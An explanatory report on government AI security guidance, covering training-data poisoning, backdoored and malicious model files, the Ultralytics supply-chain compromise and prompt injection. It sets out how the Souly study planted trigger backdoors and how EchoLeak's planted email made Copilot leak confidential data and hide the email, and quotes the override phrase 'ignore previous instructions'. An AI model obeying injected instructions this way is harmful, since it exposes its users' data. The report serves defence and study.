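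If an outsider altered the insurer's claims records, the signature would no longer match them. If an employee with a valid key added false claims, the signature would be valid, but the insurer would know whose key had approved them. A signature shows who vouched for the data but not whether that person was honest or well informed.

NSA and its partners recommend recording data's provenance, the history of where it came from and what has happened to it since, in a signed, append-only database. People can add entries but cannot change old ones. When someone crops an image, for instance, the database stores the new version as a separate entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, a program checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data.

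The record is most useful after someone has discovered a problem. If the insurer learns that one repair shop invented its claims, it can find every claim from that shop and work out which models were trained on them. It would not have discovered the fraud from the record alone, because the false claims arrived through the normal channel and have a complete history. NSA and its partners also admit that organisations may need to delete old data, which a strictly append-only database does not allow.

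Some datasets come from crawling the open web, where no curator has approved an original version that could be hashed. For these, NSA and its partners suggest trusting information only if it appears in many places. For example, a developer might keep a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one.

This idea also comes from Carlini and colleagues, who left its details to future work. It could exclude true but rare facts that appear on only one site, and it is weak against an attacker who can cheaply set up many sites. NSA and its partners advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

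**Anomaly detection** software can search the data for items that differ statistically from the rest. It would probably notice a £900,000 claim for a broken wing mirror but miss 300 invented claims for plausible amounts, which is what a careful attacker would submit. The partners' revision of the supply-chain guide added the related step of holding outside data on an isolated system and scanning it for malicious content, signs of poisoning and watermarks before moving it to internal systems.

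An organisation can also train several models on different portions of the data and compare their answers. If the poisoned data is in only one portion, the model trained on it may give different answers from the others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that this method is complex and may not be worth the expense where the risk is low. For data, they consider prevention often more effective than detection.

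Most organisations buy or download models trained by others and cannot inspect the training data. NSA and its partners advise them to consider requiring a formal certificate from the supplier that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier that never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign it.

NSA and its partners seem aware of this. They call filtering training data for large models a "best-effort endeavor", say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods, and would ideally like suppliers to provide test results as evidence. A certificate backed by such results helps a customer judge how thoroughly the supplier checked the data. Without test results, it may mainly give the customer somebody to hold responsible.

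### Outnumbering the poison

NSA and its partners recommend adding more clean data as one remedy for inaccurate training data, so that clean examples "outnumber" the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them. The agencies note that this works only during training and only if there are few poisoned examples.

The advice is similar to how most researchers reasoned until recently. They assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Five months after *AI Data Security* was published, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption.

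Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

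Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random fragments of words. The documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish, a backdoor that was harmless but easy to measure. The researchers used perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, and judged that a rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate noticeably degraded text.

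With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text.

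The extra runs with half and double the clean text test the agencies' advice most directly, because the model's size stayed the same. Doubling the clean text did not protect the models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

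The advice may work better against other kinds of poisoning. If an attacker adds false claims for red cars, genuine claims for red cars contradict them, and adding more genuine claims should move the estimate back towards the truth. But genuine documents don't contain a backdoor's strange trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't contradict what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their results. NSA and its partners give the advice under the heading of inaccurate information rather than backdoors, but they do not warn that it might fail against backdoors.

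Clean data also seems to help more when it comes after the poison. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then continued training on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why.

The study showed that a small number of documents can plant a simple backdoor, which is some way short of a complete attack on a commercial product. Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in models with more than 13 billion parameters, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the later safety training that commercial models receive, and earlier research on this is inconclusive.

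Anthropic also doubts that the finding helps attackers very much. It says their main difficulty has always been getting any chosen document into a developer's training data, rather than producing enough of them. Defenders also have an advantage because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and can still inspect the model afterwards. But split-view and frontrunning poisoning are ways to get chosen documents into training data, and 250 documents is a small target for either, which makes the two studies more worrying together.

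### Telling drift from an attack

According to NSA and its partners, a gradual decline in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, while an abrupt and dramatic decline is more likely to come from poisoning, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

The partners' own examples of drift show that data can change abruptly without an attack. One is a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres. If this happened to the insurer, every customer's recorded annual distance would rise by 61% overnight and the quotes would jump. Another is a merger that gives employees new patterns of access to data, which a security system might mistake for an intrusion. For most organisations, such events are probably much more common than poisoning, so an abrupt change is a good reason to investigate but not to assume an attack.

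The rule can also misclassify poisoning as drift. An attacker could add five false claims a month for three years, and the insurer would see quotes for red cars rise slowly, just as they would if red cars were really becoming more expensive to insure. Carlini and colleagues warned of attackers who make imperceptible changes over time that look valid to human reviewers. NSA and its partners repeat much of this warning when they discuss Wikipedia but do not apply it to their rule about drift.

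A backdoor may cause no change in a model's behavior when its trigger is absent. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuned models with a backdoor still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and did about as well on standard tests as models trained without the poison. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would see no change, gradual or abrupt. The operator would also see no change if the poison was in the data from the beginning, because there would be no earlier period without it for comparison.

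The speed of a change is by itself a weak clue to whether the cause is poisoning or drift, so it is better to look for the cause directly. Provenance records can show whether a supplier changed its units or whether one source has been contributing an unusual number of claims. In the supply-chain guide, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular performance tests and say that unexpected results may indicate poisoning or drift, but they give no rule for telling the two apart. They also warn that comparing a model's results with an older set of data is useless if someone has poisoned the older data too.

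### Evidence of real attacks

In their March 2026 supply-chain guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make a much stronger claim about how common poisoning is. They link to *AI Data Security* as confirmation that attackers already poison data.

That document does not support the claim. NSA and its partners call split-view and frontrunning poisoning "viable threats" that take little skill to carry out. They also write in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning to corrupt the learning process, and the later guide may be referring to this. But they name no victim, date or poisoned dataset, though the intelligence agencies among the signatories may know of cases they cannot discuss.

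Carlini and colleagues, whose work NSA and its partners rely on for both attacks, looked for real cases of split-view poisoning and found none. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset, they found a single match, a domain bought by a speculator who showed an advertisement in place of every image. In the other, they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one type of attack and ends in 2022.

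The guide's other piece of evidence is research on how many organisations have been victims of data poisoning. In the October 2025 edition, the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote that this research had found around 25%. It replaced the figure with "several organisations" in the March 2026 edition, but does not mention this correction in its list of significant changes.

The agency did not name the research, but it was probably a survey by IO, a company that sells a platform for managing security and privacy compliance. IO surveyed 3,001 security managers in the United Kingdom and the United States, and 26% said their organisation had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. Headlines about the result included Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

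If this was the source, the partners were right to drop the percentage. The percentage would mean that about 780 of the organisations surveyed had noticed an attack that the guide itself describes as hard to detect. The true figure could be lower, because some managers may have counted attempts, suspicions or ordinary bad data, or higher, because others may have a poisoned model and not know it.

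## Compromised models, software and suppliers

Poisoned training data is only one of the things an organisation may take in from outside when it adopts AI. In its supply-chain guide of October 2025, which it reissued with seven partner agencies in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre divides the AI supply chain into five parts:

- data, such as the insurer's claims records or a dataset bought from another company
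- models, such as a language model downloaded from a public website
- software, meaning the frameworks and code libraries that developers use to build and run models
- infrastructure and hardware, such as AI chips and the drivers and firmware that operate them
- third-party services, which range from cloud storage to a supplier that builds and runs the entire system

The agencies focus mainly on data and models. They consider the risks to AI hardware broadly similar to the risks to ordinary computers and recommend the usual precautions, such as accepting only digitally signed drivers.

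Besides the advice on quarantining and testing outside data, the partners' March revision made two additions that matter to anyone who downloads a model. Neither appears in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of significant changes. In October 2025, the centre advised organisations to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, and described similar lists for AI as still emerging. The March edition tells organisations to require and maintain both kinds of list. It also introduces a registry of approved models.

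### How a downloaded model can do harm

To share a trained model, a developer packs it into a file, a step known as serialisation, and the recipient's computer unpacks it. Some file formats hold only the weights and a description of how to combine them. Others can also hold code that runs during unpacking. If an attacker adds malicious code to such a file, the recipient's computer will run it as soon as someone loads the model, before anyone has asked the model a question. Malicious code can also be in a script that comes with the model, such as one that prepares its inputs.

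A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, needs no added program. If an attacker adjusts the weights of a claims-assessment model so that it recommends payment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase, the computer still does the same kind of arithmetic for that letter as for any other.

The third danger is malware hidden in the weights, which the agencies call stegomalware. A large model contains so many numbers that an attacker can hide pieces of a malicious program among them without noticeably changing the model's answers. Antivirus software may not scan the weights. The pieces are harmless until other code collects and runs them, which could happen when somebody loads the model or much later.

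The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using file formats that cannot contain executable code, or a loading setting that accepts only weights. They say these measures rarely have significant downsides. A safe format stops attacks that hide code in the model file, as long as the user doesn't also run scripts that came with the model. It doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights, because the format preserves them unchanged.

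A safe format offers partial protection against hidden malware. The hidden pieces can survive in the weights, but the file can no longer supply the code that reassembles them. The attacker would have to get that code onto the insurer's computer another way, perhaps through a compromised software library.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

The agencies cite unnamed research from 2025 showing that people still upload malicious model files to popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. The research was most likely a report by ReversingLabs, a software security company, about two models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models.

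Both models used Pickle, a common Python format that can run code during loading. The malicious code at the start of each file opened a connection through which an attacker could control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either file as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought this was probably because the files used an unusual type of compression.

ReversingLabs found a second weakness when it examined the files, which were damaged partway through. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions. But a computer loading the file carries out each instruction as it reaches it, so it would run the malicious code before reaching the damage. The researchers confirmed this with two harmless test files, identical except for one byte that broke the second. Picklescan warned about the intact file. For the broken one, it reported an error but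 no dangerous function, even though its code still ran.

Picklescan also has a limit that a repair cannot remove, because its basic method is to check a file against a list of functions known to be dangerous. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions outside the list that could also run code.

The case is better evidence of a weak scanner than of a widespread attack. The compression that probably hid the two models from Picklescan also prevented the standard loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs reported no victims and thought the models looked like a test of a new method. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the open-source foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, dates the discovery to February 2025, but ReversingLabs had reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

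Scanners also raise false alarms. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) examines several image-recognition models that Picklescan and a commercial scanner had flagged as malicious. A single function, which the models used for a legitimate purpose, had triggered the warnings. An organisation that sees many such warnings may start to ignore them.

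### Adopting a public model

Suppose the insurer wants to download a language model from a public site to summarise claims letters. The supply-chain guide and *Deploying AI Systems Securely* together recommend about seven steps, none of which is reliable alone.

The insurer first considers where the model comes from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise choosing a reputable provider that is open about its training data and safety tests, while still treating everything from the web as untrusted. This rules out most anonymous uploads, but it does not help if someone has broken into the provider's account or tampered with its files.

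Next, the insurer looks for a bill of materials. For a model, this should list the sources of the training data and the known limitations. For software, it lists components, so that if researchers find a flaw in a library, the insurer can check in minutes whether it uses it. But the list contains only what the supplier knows and discloses, so a poisoned dataset would appear under its usual name. Even the large organisations and government bodies for which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) wrote the guide cannot require a list from a stranger who has uploaded a free model, and can only choose a different one.

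The insurer then opens the file on an isolated computer. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, NSA and its partners say to inspect a new model in a secure development zone before running it in the organisation's normal environment. This older document is clearer on the step than the newer guide, whose quarantine section is about data. Isolation limits the damage if the file contains code that runs on loading, but an attacker can write code that stays inactive until the model is on a computer with something worth stealing.

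While the model is isolated, the insurer scans it for malicious code. In April 2024, NSA and its partners recommended using AI-specific scanners "if and when available", so they evidently didn't expect every organisation to have one. Scanners are easier to find now, but they can still miss code they were built to detect, as happened with the Hugging Face files.

For the performance test, employees might give the model 500 old letters and compare its summaries with ones people wrote. This would reveal a model that someone has damaged or that isn't good enough. A backdoor would show up only if one of the letters contained the trigger.

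If the model passes, the insurer records that exact version in its registry, with a hash so staff can confirm they are using the tested file. Every later version has to go through the same checks. The registry prevents unnoticed substitutions, but it doesn't help if the tests missed a backdoor. It also fails if an employee downloads a newer version directly.

Finally, the insurer monitors the model's inputs and outputs. The agencies note that unusual outputs could indicate a backdoor. Of the seven steps, only monitoring could catch a backdoor in use, but by then the attacker has used it at least once. Monitoring could also miss a backdoor that makes the model leave one suspicious detail out of a claim summary, because the summary would probably not look unusual.

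*Deploying AI Systems Securely* gives much shorter advice. It recommends examining the list of a model's data sources when there is one, but goes no further towards a bill of materials. It does add some useful measures. NSA and its partners want the main developer to supply a threat model, an analysis of how someone might attack the system. They also want organisations to be able to return quickly to the last version known to be good. This works well after a faulty update, but if a backdoor was present from the start, every earlier version may contain it.

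### Why a clean result proves little

One successful trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, but ruling out a backdoor would require testing every possible trigger. If a trigger could be any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and testing a million a day would take about 2,700 years. A real trigger might be longer or might not consist of words at all. Standard tests are no substitute, since the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues trained scored about as well on them as clean ones.

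The alternative is to look inside the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that techniques for explaining a model's decisions make poisoning easier to identify, but that the field is still evolving. They also suggest using models that output their reasoning, as some language models do. This offers limited protection, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. An attacker who could train a model to give a false answer could presumably train it to give an innocent explanation too.

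A search confined to the weights could also miss a backdoor elsewhere in the model. HiddenLayer, the AI security company that published the analysis by Schulz and colleagues, has described a backdoor called Agentic ShadowLogic that sits in a model's graph, the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. It intercepts and alters the model's requests to other software, while the user sees a normal conversation. A file format that keeps the graph fixed would not help if the attacker had changed the graph before saving it.

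An organisation can try to disrupt a backdoor without finding it. The agencies recommend removing some of a model's weights, compressing it or fine-tuning it before use. These methods can break up hidden malware and reduce some kinds of poisoning, but they often make the model perform worse. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, which fits this advice but also suggests that a short round of fine-tuning may not be enough. The organisation can't easily check whether the backdoor still works, because it doesn't know the trigger.

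A more thorough remedy is a reproducible build. The developer publishes the components and instructions, and the user rebuilds the model and compares the result with the published file. For a large language model, this would mean repeating the training, which few customers could afford. Rebuilding would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned training data.

The agencies became more cautious about security tools between the two editions. In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote that scanners had "proven effective against certain types" of hidden malware. The March edition drops this sentence. Both editions say that it can be hard to verify how well such tools work, and the March edition adds that users should assess a tool themselves before relying on it. This advice is sound but difficult to follow, because to test a backdoor scanner properly, the insurer would need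 a collection of backdoored models, including some made by methods that the scanner's designers had not anticipated.

### The Ultralytics compromise

Even a sound model can come with compromised software. The agencies mention a published AI library that in 2024 installed malware on users' computers to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. They don't name the library, but the description matches Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images.

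An attacker inserted malicious code into four releases of a package that Ultralytics distributed through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software. These were releases of the real package, not a fake one with a similar name, which attackers often use. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker interfered with the automated process that built the package from the project's source code.

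The first two appeared on 4 and 5 December 2024. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the miner started when a user created a model with the package, and that the miner's code was absent from the project's public repository. A careful customer could therefore have read all the source code in the repository without finding the miner.

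The second of these releases was meant to fix the first, but ReversingLabs reported that it contained the same malicious code because the maintainers hadn't found the real point of entry. A clean release followed later that day. On 7 December, the attacker published two more malicious versions, using an old access token that the project had never cancelled.

Nobody knows how many computers were affected. The 61 million downloads cited by Schulz and colleagues are the package's total, and most had nothing to do with the attack. The malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours. The third version sent information from each victim's computer to a web service that stored only the first 100 messages, and Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. Each machine sent two messages, so the stored messages came from about 50 machines, at 24 internet addresses. Of these machines, 44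 were running GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, so in most of the recorded cases a program had probably fetched the newest version without anyone deciding to install it.

The attack shows the value and limits of provenance records. Ultralytics used a system that records how each release was published. The first two malicious releases had genuine records because they came from the project's own build process. The last two had none, and a program that required a record would have rejected them. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once installation tools check the records.

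PyPI also advises developers to pin the exact versions of the packages they use, which would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier version of Ultralytics. This is in tension with the June 2026 advice from the heads of the Five Eyes agencies to install updates faster, since the customers who updated first got the miner. Briefly testing each update on an isolated machine before installing it is a reasonable compromise, provided that it doesn't delay urgent fixes for weeks.

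### The intrusion at Anthropic

Suppliers can also expose an organisation through services it didn't consider part of its AI. As evidence, the Australian Cyber Security Centre cited one survey in October 2025 in which about 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak, and another in which 13% reported breaches of their AI systems. The March edition replaces these figures with "the majority" and "several", and neither edition names the surveys.

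In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, said that its AI agents had found ways into the internal systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party business software rather than Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral carried out the test under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to look for security flaws. The software's suppliers have not been publicly identified.

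Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its spokesperson told the Washington Post that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The company had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

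The two companies disagree about what the test showed. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours would cover only the successful part of the work, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice. Its draft report, quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), described the findings as a wake-up call for every company in the United States.

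Both companies had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic had its reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's request. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he also called connections to third-party applications a huge problem for everyone.

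The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend assessing suppliers' security, monitoring them afterwards, and writing audit rights and a division of responsibilities into contracts. That advice would apply well to this case, but their section on third-party services concerns suppliers of AI tools and platforms. They leave ordinary business software to their general guidance on supply chains. A company could check every model it downloads and still be vulnerable to the route that Cathedral used.

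According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. An organisation can do this only if it knows which products connect to its systems and can manage without them for a while.

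## Prompt injection and other manipulated inputs

An attacker without access to a model's training data, files or suppliers can still manipulate its inputs once it is in use. The insurer's language model might pass every check before adoption and still behave in unintended ways because of one letter from a customer.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make the model act against the wishes of its operator or user. It is indirect when the instructions are in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, instead of in the user's request. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in ways people hardly notice, so that a model misjudges it.

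### Sorting the hard cases

In *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, ASD's ACSC illustrates prompt injection with the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt. Users found that they could have ChatGPT play a character called DAN who was free of the usual safety restrictions. OpenAI tried to stop this, but users got around its efforts several times with new versions of the prompt.

Most researchers would now call DAN a jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose wishes the attacker defies. In a jailbreak, a user defies the model's designer, usually to get harmful material, while in a prompt injection somebody else defies the user, for example to steal the user's data or have the model send unauthorised emails. The usage is not settled, however, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) still lists DAN as an example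 of prompt injection.

The label affects who can respond. An insurer can block the account of a customer who jailbreaks its chatbot. But if an outsider hijacks an employee's assistant by email, blocking the employee's account punishes the victim.

| Case | Who supplies the input | Why it works | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user has ChatGPT play DAN | The user | The model drops its safety rules | Jailbreak |
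| A customer gets the insurer's chatbot to recite its confidential standing instructions | The user | The model follows the customer instead of the insurer | Direct prompt injection |
| An email tells an assistant to forward its owner's messages | An outsider | The model treats text it should summarise as a request | Indirect prompt injection |
| A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it | An outsider | The model treats text it should assess as a request | Indirect prompt injection |
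| A slightly speeded-up song passes a copyright check | The person uploading it | The checker misjudges the recording | Adversarial example |

Another example from ASD's ACSC involves a music-sharing service that uses AI to check uploads for copyright. Someone speeds up a protected song just enough to pass the check while listeners still recognise it. The song contains no instruction, and the checker need not be a language model. The checker has learned to separate protected from unprotected recordings in a way that differs slightly from how a listener would, and the attacker looks for a change that alters the checker's result without stopping listeners from recognising the song.

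A photograph could fall into either category. If a claimant retouches a picture of a car so that the insurer's model overestimates the damage, the picture is an adversarial example. If the claimant writes "approve this claim" on paper in the picture and the model follows the instruction, it is indirect prompt injection.

A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch the song or the retouched photograph. The March 2026 supply-chain guide, which New Zealand's cyber security centre also published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, covers such inputs under "evasion attacks", meaning inputs designed to get past a security tool such as a spam filter. The agencies recommend adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to difficult inputs while it is learning, and monitoring afterwards. Neither measure fully solves the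 problem. Nasr and colleagues report that researchers regularly break published defences against adversarial examples with variants of simple, known attacks.

### How the agencies' definition changed

In January 2024, ASD's ACSC and its partners defined prompt injection as an attempt to insert "malicious instructions or hidden commands" into an AI system. This definition could cover commands hidden in an email, but the only example given was DAN, in which the user types the commands. A talk given the month before, *37C3 New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2023), had already distinguished attacks by the user from attacks by a third party, and classed DAN as an attack by the user.

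*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which NSA and its partners published three months later, mentions prompt injection only in a parenthesis, as an example of harmful input. It advises organisations to check all input data and remove anything harmful. This advice appears under the heading of securing APIs, and the agencies did not mention emails or documents.

By March 2026, the supply-chain guide described indirect prompt injection as a model mistaking part of the data for an instruction. This is much closer to how researchers understand the problem, though the guide classifies it as data poisoning. Unlike poisoned training data, an injected instruction works on a model that nobody has altered. Both terms apply when someone plants an instruction in a knowledge base, a collection of documents that a model consults while answering, such as the insurer's repair manuals.

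In the May 2026 guide to AI agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe phishing emails with hidden prompts that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They name web search as another route for prompt injection. They recommend filters for prompt injection but say that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

The web version of *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* still has the 2024 definition and the DAN example, which make the danger seem to come from an organisation's own users. The supply-chain guide links to this older account for general advice on using AI.

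### Why filters cannot remove the flaw

The argument that prompt injection has no complete repair, at least in current language models, can be set out in five steps:

1. A language model receives a single sequence of text. Before the model starts, the surrounding software joins the insurer's standing instructions, an employee's request and the customer's letter into one prompt.
2. The model does only one thing with the sequence, which is to predict what text should come next. It has no separate mechanisms for carrying out instructions and for handling data.
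3. Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the markers are part of the same text, and training only makes obedience less likely.
4. A filter placed in front of the model therefore has to recognise a harmful instruction by its meaning. "Please send the file to the assessor" may be harmless in one letter and an attack in another, and an attacker can reword it in endless ways.
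5. Some attacks will therefore get through, unless the filter is so strict that it also blocks a great deal of ordinary text.

The conclusion is only that filters and training cannot guarantee safety. We can't infer from it how often they fail, and every step of the argument would still hold if a filter stopped 999 attacks in 1,000.

Many security specialists compare the problem with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose the insurer's website asks for a surname and puts the visitor's answer, unchecked, into a command to find that customer. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the command and might get every customer's record.

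The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever is in the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command, so the insurer does not have to recognise malicious surnames.

The UK NCSC suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, one of the centre's technical directors argued that the comparison was dangerous because it encouraged people to expect a similar remedy. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, points out that a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query. The model processes everything in the prompt as text from which to predict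 more text, so there may never be a complete fix.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and harm of such attacks on a language model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

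SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases, and it took a decade of breaches before safer methods became standard. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat this pattern as companies add language models to most of their software.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and the documents they can open. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack, which Aim Security named EchoLeak, worked:

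1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents as background.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the address, including the details, to the attacker.

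The employee wouldn't have to click on anything. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would see at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had three defences. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the email was worded like a normal request to a colleague. A second program removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. Having several layers of defence is good practice, but the researchers found a way through all of these.

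Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that such an attack was possible against a widely used product, but not that criminals were carrying it out. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI system in commercial use, which overstates a demonstration by researchers. They also write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. This is doubtful because Rehberger and others had demonstrated indirect prompt injection in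 commercial products in 2024.

### The agencies' advice and a single message

The advice to sanitise inputs works best when the insurer knows what an input should look like. For example, a program can reject an age that isn't a number or a postcode in the wrong format. Letters are harder to check because they can contain any sentence, and the harmful part of the EchoLeak email was ordinary English.

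Sanitising can still remove some of what an attack depends on. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly began stripping certain links and images from outside emails before Copilot read them. This closes one way of getting data out, however the attacker words the instructions. David C is much more doubtful about lists of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can rephrase them.

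Both *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* and *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advise organisations to watch for frequent, repetitive inputs. These can be a sign of automated prompt injection, as ASD's ACSC says, but in an attack like EchoLeak the insurer would see only one email, one question from an employee and one answer. An attacker could send the same email to a thousand companies without any of them noticing repetition. The attacker could also test the attack beforehand on a private subscription to the same product, and the tests wouldn't appear in the victims' logs.

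The advice is more useful when an attacker has to practise on the target. Someone trying to jailbreak the insurer's own chatbot may need hundreds of attempts, which the insurer can detect. David C also expects most attackers to have to refine their methods, and recommends looking for failed requests to other software, which may reveal an attack early.

Logs also have to cover requests made by the AI service itself. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a hidden instruction in an email made the tool search the user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the AI service rather than from the user's computer, so the user's employer might have had no record of it.

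### Putting the boundary outside the model

Even if a language model can never reliably separate instructions from data, system designers can enforce that separation in ordinary software around it. EchoLeak would have failed at the second step if the software had prevented Copilot from combining an outsider's email with confidential documents in one answer, however persuasive the email was.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this approach. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it leaves the model unchanged and checks each action based on where its data came from. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a customer's letter and email the summary to the claims team. The assistant's plan is a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. If instructions in the letter lead the model to try to send the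 customer's file to an outside address, CaMeL can block the action because the address came from the letter and not from the employee.

David C also recommends such safeguards and cites a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads something written by an outsider, it should have no more permissions than that outsider. The insurer would not let a stranger search its claims records, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to search them either.

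Experimental evidence supports relying on ordinary software. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Across more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a program that checked the model's answers for secrets before passing them on, and it let none through in 15,000 attacks.

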